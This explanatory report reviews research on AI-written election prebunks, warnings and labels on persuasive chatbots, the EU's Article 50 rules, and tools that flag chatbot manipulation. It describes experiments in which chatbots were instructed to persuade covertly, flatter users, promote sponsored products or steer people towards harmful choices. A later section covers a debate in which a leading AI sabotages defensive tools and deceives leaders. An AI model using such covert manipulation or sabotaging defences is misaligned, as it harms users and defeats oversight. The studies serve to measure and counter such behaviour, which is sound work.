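Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 without a prebunk and went from 4.85 to 4.78 with one. The prebunk therefore blocked the Breitbart article's effect but hardly changed what people already believed. The difference was largest for voter rolls, where the article raised belief by 1.01 points without a prebunk and by 0.05 with one. The blue shift article did not raise belief even among people who had no prebunk.

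A smaller difference in belief remained a week later. The prebunks also reduced the fall in people's confidence that officials would count votes accurately nationwide. That benefit was no longer detectable after a week, although Caltech's account says it still was.

The researchers also concluded that purely AI-written prebunks worked as well as human-reviewed ones, but the evidence for this is thin. They had reviewed only the voter fraud article, so they were also comparing one rumour with four others, and they had not planned the comparison in advance. The study included no prebunk written entirely by people. The researchers are more cautious in places in the journal version, which covers the same 4,293 voters. Its abstract, reproduced in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, describes the prebunks as having "modestly offset declines" in confidence.

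### Articles and chatbots around the 2024 vote

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's second experiment, which used a new survey much closer to the election. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, 5,432 registered voters took part, and 4,385 of them answered again between 11 and 15 November, after Trump had won. The rumours concerned either non-citizens swinging elections in Arizona and Nevada, or voter rolls full of dead and impossibly old people. A control group received AI-written material about making a voting plan and about the voting rights of people convicted of serious crimes. Everyone then read two real articles promoting the rumours.

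This time GPT-4o wrote the prebunks. Most participants received them through a chatbot, while about 11% read the same material as plain articles. The chatbot presented the two prebunks in turn and asked for the participant's reaction to each. Three AI components ran each conversation. One classified the participant's reply, for example as a question or a disagreement, another tracked progress through a fixed script, and the third wrote the response.

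The table combines both formats and gives effects in points on a scale from 0 to 10, relative to the control group.

| Group | Rumour belief beforehand | Effect on belief, at once | Effect on belief, after the vote | Effect on confidence in the national count, at once | Effect on confidence, after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.08 (within chance) |
| Democrats | 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.07 (within chance) | +0.11 (within chance) | +0.09 (within chance) |
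| Independents | 4.4 | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.14 (within chance) | +0.07 (within chance) |
| Republicans | 7.1 | −0.31 | −0.19 (within chance) | +0.25 | +0.06 (within chance) |

The prebunks initially worked about equally well in every party, with no sign of a backlash among Republicans. But a shift of 0.3 points is small compared with the gap of more than 4 points between Republicans and Democrats. About three-fifths of the overall effect on belief remained after the vote, but the party groups are too small to show reliably in which parties it lasted.

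The election result affected confidence much more than the prebunks did. People whose side wins tend to trust the count more, which political scientists call the winner effect. After Trump won, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to otherwise similar Democrats, roughly six times the prebunks' immediate effect. The result also made this a fairly easy test of whether the prebunks' protection lasts, because the voters most inclined to believe the rumours had little reason to dispute the outcome.

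Belief in rumours on the topic participants had not been assigned also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the vote. The researchers see this as evidence of broader resistance. It could also reflect general suspicion, which only a test with accurate reports of election problems could rule out.

Linegar and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. In a simple comparison, the article reduced belief in the rumour by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, but the chatbot increased confidence in the national count by 0.20 and the article by 0.02. Both differences could have been due to chance, because only 624 people were given articles.

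Low engagement may have weakened the chatbot's effect, since 31% of the people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. Excluding them and people who had barely opened the articles raised the combined effect on belief from 0.32 to 0.46. The larger figure is less trustworthy because people were more likely to neglect the prebunking chatbot than the control one, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways. An election office choosing between the formats could reasonably start with the article, which is cheaper and showed no clear disadvantage.

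### Warning people about AI itself

A warning about the source does not have to list specific rumours. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning in two experiments with 1,223 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and produce falsehoods. The researchers then measured trust in AI-generated information and, separately, agreement with statements about the theory.

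In the first experiment, the warning lowered trust in AI but barely changed the article's influence. The article was also about as influential when it was attributed to a human as when it was attributed to ChatGPT.

The second experiment used a longer warning, which told readers that AI can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to fake experts. The article then did this, citing a non-existent Professor Michael Roberts for a 30% increase in innovation and patent filings. Trust fell again, but the warning reduced the article's influence by only 0.25 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A 77-word debunking after the article produced a statistically significant reduction of 0.36. Participants who received both the warning and the debunking gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

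This does not show that debunking works better than a warning, because the difference between the two could be due to chance. An experiment with about 100 people in each group would miss a true effect of 0.25 more than half the time. The debunking also listed criticisms of trickle-down economics, so it may have worked partly as an opposing argument.

Other evidence is more favourable to warnings. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* describes an experiment in which 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining how AI can mislead reduced both trust in AI and the misleading article's influence. Adding an educational activity reduced both further, but neither approach eliminated the article's influence.

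*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a review of 24 trials with more than 33,000 participants, which also supports explaining in advance how AI systems work and make mistakes. Such explanations lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Source warnings most likely have a small effect on beliefs that Spearing and colleagues' experiments were too small to detect reliably. But people can rate a text as less credible and still use its claims when they reason, so the review does not show how large the effect on beliefs is.

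### Why distrust can leave an argument standing

A debunking can show readers which arguments to drop and why, while a general warning says only that some claims may be false. Suppose a reader of an article with seven arguments thinks each has an 80% chance of being true, and a general warning lowers that to 65%. The reader trusts the source less but still expects four or five of the arguments to be sound and has no reason to discard any particular one, so the conclusion still looks well supported.

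Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants knew too little about economics to find the flaws themselves. Research on mental models, the explanations people build of how things work, supports this by showing that a correction works better when it helps people see why the earlier information was wrong. Knowledge could also explain why discrediting a source worked in earlier research. *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied less on misinformation when its source was discredited after they had read it. The stories in that study were about events such as a restaurant closing, which most readers could explain in another way.

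Overconfidence may also play a part. People tend to overestimate how well they detect misinformation, so they may accept that AI misleads others but assume that they would notice it themselves. Some participants may already have agreed with the article's conclusion.

### Before or after the falsehood

In the most direct comparison covered here, debunking worked slightly better than prebunking. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a prebunk first and others a debunk afterwards. Both roughly halved the odds of strong agreement with the false claim. Debunks reduced agreement slightly more and lowered the share of people willing to pass the article on approvingly by an extra 3 percentage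 points. Timing may not explain the difference, because the prebunks warned about misleading strategies in general while the debunks refuted the claim itself.

Debunking also looks more effective in experiments than it is in ordinary life, because every participant assigned to see the correction sees it. Outside experiments, many people who read a falsehood never see the correction. Prebunking avoids that problem only if the people running it know which falsehoods are coming and can reach the public before the falsehoods do.

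### Choosing the rumours and the facts

The template needs an article that already promotes the rumour, so it works best for claims that return at every election. Belief in the tested rumours was widespread at the outset, so many participants had probably met them before, and the experiments therefore tested a mixture of prebunking and debunking. A false story about one polling station on election day would be much harder to handle, because officials would have to notice it, establish the facts and reach voters within hours, and a language model speeds up only the writing. Sinclair told Caltech that verified information is still expensive to produce.

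Automating the earlier steps is still at the research stage. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a system that identifies COVID-19 misinformation and writes replies, but its developers tested it only on stored data, not real users. *On (Mis)Information* (Linegar, 2026) proposes "pre-bolstering", or defending trust in an institution before rumours target it. This removes the need to predict the rumour, but it is a good idea only if the institution deserves the trust.

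Someone also has to decide what counts as false, and election rumours often draw unjustified conclusions from accurate data. For example, voter rolls do contain outdated entries, but this does not mean that anyone used them to change a result. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to show how small any real discrepancies are, so the quality of the prebunk depends on the facts supplied to the model. In 2024 those facts came from a CISA page that is no longer online.

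Official sources can also be less persuasive to the people a campaign most needs to reach. Bruns and colleagues found that naming the European Commission as the author made no difference overall. Among people with little trust in the European Union, however, the Commission's debunks reduced the misleading article's credibility less than unsigned ones did. This finding is tentative because the researchers measured trust after the experiment, and the experiment itself could have affected it.

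Linegar and colleagues argue that prebunking is not censorship, and it does leave the original claims available. But whoever supplies the facts has a lot of power over which claims voters learn to dismiss. A government that had rigged an election could label an accurate report of ballot stuffing a rumour and give the model false assurances to use as facts. The model might then produce a polished prebunk of that report. Election offices that use such a tool should therefore publish the evidence behind every prebunk, so that journalists and opposition parties can check it.

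## Labels and warnings on persuasive chatbots

Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer chatbots in the European Union have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. In an experiment from the week before, such a label made no measurable difference to how far a chatbot moved people's political views, because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Telling people that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion halved its effect. American researchers then found that a short general warning may work about as well. Warnings about chatbots that flatter their users or sell them products have done much less, so a warning's effect depends on its content and on whether people have a reason to argue back.

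### What Article 50 requires

The rule comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems or offer them under their own name, and to deployers, which use the systems professionally. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot from the start of their first interaction. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect its origin, though systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

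The rules on text leave gaps that a propagandist could use. A deployer doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person has properly reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility, so a slanted news site with a human editor can publish such articles unlabelled. The law firm guide Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a voluntary code of practice requires an invisible watermark in plain text only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because shorter texts cannot yet carry one reliably. Most social media comments are shorter than that, so they need no watermark under the code.

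In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) explains that the notice on a chatbot should help people make informed decisions about the chatbot's output, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. The Commission adds in its press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), that recognising AI reduces the risk of deception and manipulation. This assumes that people often fail to recognise an AI and would weigh its arguments differently if they recognised it.

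Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. Political persuasion is not among the examples. When an AI agent carries out tasks for someone, the European Commission also expects that person to be disclosed. This would reveal a sponsor but not necessarily the sponsor's aim, and Article 50 does not require operators to disclose that they have instructed a chatbot to persuade.

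### One chatbot with three different notices

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with intent disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. The experiment used 60 policy proposals on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in earlier research by Hackenburg's team, so that there would be an effect for a label to reduce.

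Each participant rated one policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the proposal again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. The survey presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the proposal. The researchers varied only the notice, and the server running the chatbot received no information about which notice a participant had seen. The last column of the table counts participants who used at least one explicit phrase of disagreement, such as "not convinced".

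| Notice | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, shown for at least 10 seconds, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| Intent disclosure | The same card, plus the position the chatbot would promote and its actual instructions, then a banner about its goal | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

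After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). They estimate a reduction on all 60 issues, but this consistency is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average.

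The shifts with no notice and with the AI label look the same, but a small or noisy experiment could also miss a real difference. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically equivalent to none. They then tested the claim that the label lowers persuasion by at least 3.7 points and the claim that it raises persuasion by at least that much. If the data contradict both, they indicate that the true effect lies between those limits.

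The adjusted difference was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. Its distance from each limit, measured in standard errors, is:

(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.1

(3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 3.0

Both figures are well above 1.64, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the data contradict both claims. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval (−1.97 to 2.08) fits inside the limits. The label could still have reduced persuasion by about 2 points, or a sixth of the chatbot's effect, but a much larger reduction is very unlikely.

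Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them little new information. When asked afterwards who they had been talking to, 98 to 99% of people in every group said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

The effect of intent disclosure is harder to interpret. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may be reluctant to admit that it did, so some of the reduction could be in what they reported rather than what they thought. The disclosure also combined several facts, including that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which probably made the campaign look dishonest. A campaign that openly stated its purpose might lose less than half of its effect, and a regulator would learn less about that case from this experiment.

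### A short general warning

A requirement to publish every chatbot's instructions would be hard to enforce, but anyone can issue a general warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may select information to favour one side. The warning did not mention the topic of the coming conversation.

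In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either factual or emotional arguments. The outcome measure combined four attitude questions with a decision about which of two non-profits should receive $100. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect on this measure by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The donation decision makes it somewhat less likely that people merely wanted to appear unmoved, though the researchers do not report it separately in their main results.

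The second experiment used Grok 4.5 and 15 political questions, such as the death penalty and the minimum wage. Some of its 1,216 participants read the general warning, while others were also told which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Telling people the chatbot's side may therefore add little to the general warning, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of a couple of points.

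Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The estimate is less certain than this interval implies, because pooling the same results in points gives a reduction of 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who had no warning. The two calculations weight topics differently, so neither ratio is definitive.

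Another feature of the design could have had the opposite effect, making the measured percentage reduction smaller than the true one. The chatbot usually argued against whatever a person already believed. People who give an extreme answer often give a slightly milder one when asked again, and here that drift would look like persuasion. It would occur with or without a warning, so it would inflate the total change without affecting the reduction in points, which would then be a smaller share of the total.

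The warning did not noticeably reduce people's general trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale relative to the unwarned group, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging by the confidence interval, a loss of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely.

### Persuasion knowledge

Both teams base their warnings on persuasion knowledge theory, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. According to the theory, people gradually learn how others try to influence them. When they recognise a message as an attempt at persuasion, they draw on that knowledge and examine the message more critically. The theory also predicts that disclosure will be useless when the purpose is already obvious, as in a television advertisement, because it tells people nothing new.

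The British results fit this explanation well. With intent disclosure, participants were 0.71 points more aware, on a seven-point scale, that someone had tried to persuade them. They also reported arguing back more in their heads, by 0.49 points, and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Anger barely changed and stayed near the bottom of the scale. This counts against a rival explanation, psychological reactance, in which people resist mainly because they resent pressure.

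Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so the order of events is uncertain. People who had not changed their minds might have concluded afterwards that they must have been arguing back. Even participants who saw no disclosure scored above the midpoint on average when asked whether they had noticed the persuasion, perhaps because the survey had mentioned a campaign. Disclosure could have a larger effect when a chatbot appears to have no sponsor.

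### Labels and warnings that did not reduce influence

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two other studies that support the finding that persuasion depends little on whether people think the source is an AI. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a similar amount whether people thought it was an AI or a human. The second result can't be explained by people having already guessed that they were talking to an AI, since the chatbot's arguments also worked on those who thought it was human.

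*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made people judge online content as less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

The clearest challenge to warnings in general comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. The 2,610 people who completed the experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had all been in a dispute with someone they knew. Each discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. They saw either no banner above the chat or one with one of three notices. The mildest identified the chatbot as an AI, another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships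 and well-being.

The AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less likely to want to use it again. But users remained about as convinced that they were in the right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

The paper's title is slightly too strong for this evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. A small benefit therefore remains possible, but the data do not fit an effect as large as the 0.25 that intent disclosure achieved in the British experiment.

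A shopping experiment found a similar result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choices would have produced a sponsored pick 20% of the time. Among people who used a chatbot instructed to promote these books, 61.2% picked one. The share was 55.5% when the researchers also warned people in advance and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book.

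That decrease was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true change probably lies between a fall of 12.5 percentage points and a rise of 1 point. Even a fall of 12.5 points would remove only about 30% of the chatbot's effect above the 20% baseline. Many participants also failed to connect the labels with bias in the advice. The warned group averaged 35% on a score of 0 to 100% for identifying promoted books.

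### When a warning is likely to work

A warning probably works only if it gives people information they lack and they are willing and able to use it against the message. A label that identifies a chatbot as an AI gives most users almost no new information. A warning about political persuasion gives them some, and many people can think of objections to a policy once they start looking.

Someone who has described a quarrel to a chatbot has less reason to look for flaws in a reply that takes their side. They may accept that the chatbot flatters people in general and still feel that it is right about their quarrel. A shopper can likewise recognise that a book recommendation is sponsored and reasonably decide that the book looks good anyway. People also need to be able to spot the flaws, which may be why Spearing and colleagues' warning did little to protect readers from a misleading article on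 economics.

This account also explains why trust is a poor measure of how well a warning protects users. The sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence, while the American political warning reduced influence without a detectable loss of trust in AI. An organisation that compares warnings by asking users how much they trust the chatbot could easily choose a less effective one.

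This account is pieced together from a few experiments that differ in topic, model and outcome, and one result doesn't fully fit it. If motive mattered a lot, disclosing intent should have provoked more counterarguing among a policy's opponents than among its supporters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested for this and found no difference. A better test would put the same warning on chatbots that flatter, sell or campaign, and vary how much participants know about the subject.

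Practice with AI errors might teach people skills that a warning cannot. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) applies inoculation theory to AI education and argues that students learn more from encountering AI errors under guidance than from being told that errors occur. The proposal is based on informal classroom observation, and Komissarov describes it as untested in this setting.

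### Repeated warnings

People often stop noticing a message they see every day. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and gives it as a reason to keep notices proportionate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that intent disclosure may become less effective with repetition. Their experiment and the American ones covered only one conversation per person, so they don't show how quickly that would happen.

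A general warning is probably more vulnerable to habituation. If it appeared on every chat, a typical user would see it about 200 times for each political conversation, and few political conversations would involve a chatbot instructed to persuade. Users would learn, correctly, that the warning rarely applies.

A disclosure of persuasive intent would appear only when an operator had instructed the chatbot to persuade, so it would be rarer and more informative than a general warning. Other options are to show the general warning only when a conversation turns to politics, or to have software issue warnings during the chat. Limiting the warning to political conversations would reduce repetition, but the system would have to recognise political persuasion reliably.

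### Operators who will not disclose

Intent disclosure depends on the operator, which may lie or leave it out. The agency behind the network of fake local newsrooms invented its journalists, and an organisation willing to do that is unlikely to publish its chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest building on the EU's political advertising rules, which already require advertisers to identify political advertisements, name the sponsor and explain how they use personal data for targeting.

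An auditor could compare the public disclosure with the chatbot's instructions. This is feasible when a political party or well-known company runs the chatbot, but much harder when a foreign operator runs an open-weight model (one anybody can download) on its own computers.

Chatbots are less persuasive when they hide their intent. When Salvi and colleagues instructed the shopping chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. This halved the effect above the 20% baseline, a much larger reduction than warnings and labels produced. Velez and colleagues likewise conclude from their eight-week experiment that a company has to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. Open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to cause a backlash from customers.

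But an operator can argue openly without disclosing its instructions. The chatbot in the British experiment did this when there was no notice, and it achieved the full 12.6 points. An operator therefore loses nothing by leaving out the disclosure unless somebody finds out. General warnings have an advantage because a school, an election office or a social network can deliver them without the operator's cooperation.

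AI labels might also be more useful where people mistake software for humans, as they may in a comment thread, a setting the British results do not cover. Boissin and colleagues' finding suggests that a label would not make the arguments less persuasive, but the label could still reveal that a crowd of apparent supporters is all run by one operator's software.

### Resistance to accurate information

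A warning that someone wants to persuade you applies equally to a propagandist and to a health service. Chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and warnings might weaken this effect too, because persuasion knowledge theory does not imply that people would resist only misleading chatbots. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect of warnings on beneficial persuasion to future research. Both political experiments measured attitudes on questions where reasonable people disagree, so they cannot show whether warned users discount false claims more than true ones.

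Suppose accurate chatbots move people 12 points towards a well-founded view, misleading ones move them 12 points away, and a warning halves both effects. If three-quarters of persuasive conversations are misleading, the warning cuts the average shift away from the well-founded view from 6 points to 3. If three-quarters are accurate, it cuts the average shift towards that view from 6 points to 3. In neither case does the warning make people better at telling accurate chatbots from misleading ones, so whether it helps depends on how many of the conversations are misleading.

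Disclosure rules could also favour dishonest operators. In the British experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. A public body that followed the rules would lose persuasive power and some goodwill that a covert competitor would keep. The remedy is partly to enforce the rules and partly to word the notices better. A notice that states a chatbot's purpose and links to its evidence may harm an honest campaign less than one that reveals an instruction to deceive, but this needs testing.

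### The remaining effect

Even after reading the chatbot's instructions, people moved 6.3 points towards its position. In the earlier British experiments, professional canvassers with no such disclosure moved people 6.9 points. The comparison is rough, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr selected persuadable issues and did not subtract the change after a neutral conversation. Still, a chatbot with a prominent warning may be about as persuasive as a trained human without one, and it can talk to many thousands of people at once.

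Making the notice more memorable would help only partly. About 79% of participants correctly recalled the intent disclosure afterwards. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in. That would still leave about 4.5 points, or a third, of the 13.1-point shift with an AI label.

Outside an experiment, the disclosure could do more by discouraging people from starting the conversation. Only 15 of the 1,025 participants who reached a card with either notice left before the chat began, but they were in a paid study. A voter who receives an unsolicited message has no such reason to stay. If disclosure halved both the number of people who engaged and the average shift among them, the effect on the population would fall by three-quarters. The people who still chose to talk might be those who already agreed with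 the campaign, leaving it fewer people to persuade.

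## AI assistants that check messages for the user

A warning leaves people to find the flaws in an argument themselves. An AI assistant that reads the same messages could point some of them out, and two research teams built such assistants in 2026. In one experiment, labels on a chatbot's manipulative replies cut its influence by about three-quarters, but the labels came from the chatbot's own plans. When the researchers asked another model to find the manipulation from the text alone, it did barely better than chance.

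### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for such assistants in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, a superintelligent AI wins the trust of political and business leaders and then kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in this story while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same.

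One of the two defences he proposes against superhuman persuasion is to give people AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. A persuader would then face both the person and "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". Running the assistant locally matters because a company can change an assistant that runs on its servers, or read whatever that assistant reads.

The other defence is a less uniform information ecosystem. Buterin welcomes the drift of public discussion from Twitter towards a more fragmented internet, even if the process is chaotic. If everyone reads the same feed, whoever controls it can reach everyone. With many separate communities, a persuader has to win over each one, and people in one may notice something odd happening in another. However, corrections also have to spread between communities.

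Buterin concedes that universal adoption would be very difficult within a few years, and suggests equipping decision makers first.

### Who would build the analysers

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the proposal skips the hardest part. In his scenario, nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal analyser to give people. He added that nobody can build a capable enough analyser until about 2028, and by then the leading AI may already be working to undermine whoever tries. He challenged Buterin to write a full alternative scenario, and predicted that it would run into trouble over who builds the tools and how they reach people.

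Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, added to the objection by asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that the best defensive tools would come from the best AIs, which could supply poor versions if they were cooperating against humans.

As a partial answer, Tom Davidson suggested that a company's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that an omission would convince enough people, since the AI could work conspicuously on many defensive projects and neglect only those that threatened it. Davidson agreed that a company probably wouldn't make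 the effort. After a comment from Lukas Finnveden, Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and pushed for defences.

The objection is strong if the persuader is a hostile superintelligence, because a loyal analyser has to exist before the persuader gets too far ahead. It is much weaker for present-day propagandists, who often use the same commercial models as everyone else. Against them, an assistant's usefulness depends on whether it can recognise manipulation and whether people will use it.

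### Scanning notifications and scam messages

Buterin cites Message Checker, an app from the Taiwanese company Gogolook, as an example of an early pilot. mashdigi's *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app* reports that the app launched in Taiwan in October 2023, after launching in Brazil. It reads a phone's notifications, so it can cover several messaging services at once. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, points out that this avoids having to intercept encrypted messages.

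Much of the detection consists of looking things up. According to mashdigi, the app draws on Gogolook's list of risky web domains, on fact-checking organisations and on a database that monitors cryptocurrency transactions. Gogolook's *Anti-Fraud Service* describes a pop-up alert that the user sees when a risky link arrives. Lookups work well for known scam sites and old rumours, but they cannot catch a new argument that contains no link and that nobody has checked.

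Meta is testing a more flexible tool in WhatsApp, called Scam Alert, with a limited group of users (Meta, 2026). Once someone turns it on, a small model on their phone examines messages from people outside their contacts. Meta trained the model on scams that users had reported. The model looks for similar wording and conversational structure, so it could catch scams that are not on any list. Only the recipient sees the warning, and they can then block the sender, report the chat, carry on or mark the chat as trusted.

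### AI Watchdog

Unlike those two apps, the tool in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) looks for manipulation by a chatbot that the user has chosen to talk to. It appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. After each exchange, the software sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has short definitions of five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, introducing a topic the user never raised, and encouraging harm. If the model finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user to think again about the exchange.

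The researchers tested the dog on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. They instructed the chatbot to use one of the tactics in 10 of its 28 replies. For example, it described one hotel warmly but gave only one plain sentence to a nearby rival with better ratings and a lower price. The researchers counted how many manipulative replies people flagged and how often they followed the chatbot's lead.

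| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's lead | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert reduced compliance by more than chance could explain. Half of the people without help picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the alert. But with only 30 people per group, the experiment doesn't show that the alert works better than a briefing, or that requiring a written reply makes the alert less effective.

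Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative replies. The dismissible alert therefore changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. It may have led them to examine the chatbot's suggestions more carefully, or just made them more likely to refuse any suggestion. The main results cover only choices that followed manipulative replies, so they can't show which explanation is right. Participants also didn't have to pay for the hotel, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own money.

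### DISARM

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface, DISARM, that gives users much more detail. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupts with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Every manipulative reply has a small tag that describes the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on the reply see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be affecting them and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label covers the whole conversation.

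In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions for someone who had asked about managing money. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Their belief moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. After adjusting for topic, the researchers estimate the difference at 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

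DISARM rarely led people to confront the chatbot. They argued with the content of its advice in 28% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance. This suggests people can discount advice without saying so. However, as with intent disclosure, some of the reduction may only be in what people were willing to report.

The result shows what a perfect detector might achieve. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write down which tactic and hidden aim it would use, if any, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. A real manipulator will not supply one. Smith and colleagues also tried detection from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, a language model did the same, and the team compared the labels using a statistic called kappa:

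κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 70% of replies and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4. For agreement between the two researchers, κ was between 0.35 and 0.49. For agreement between the model and the researchers, it was between 0.01 and 0.11, which is close to guessing.

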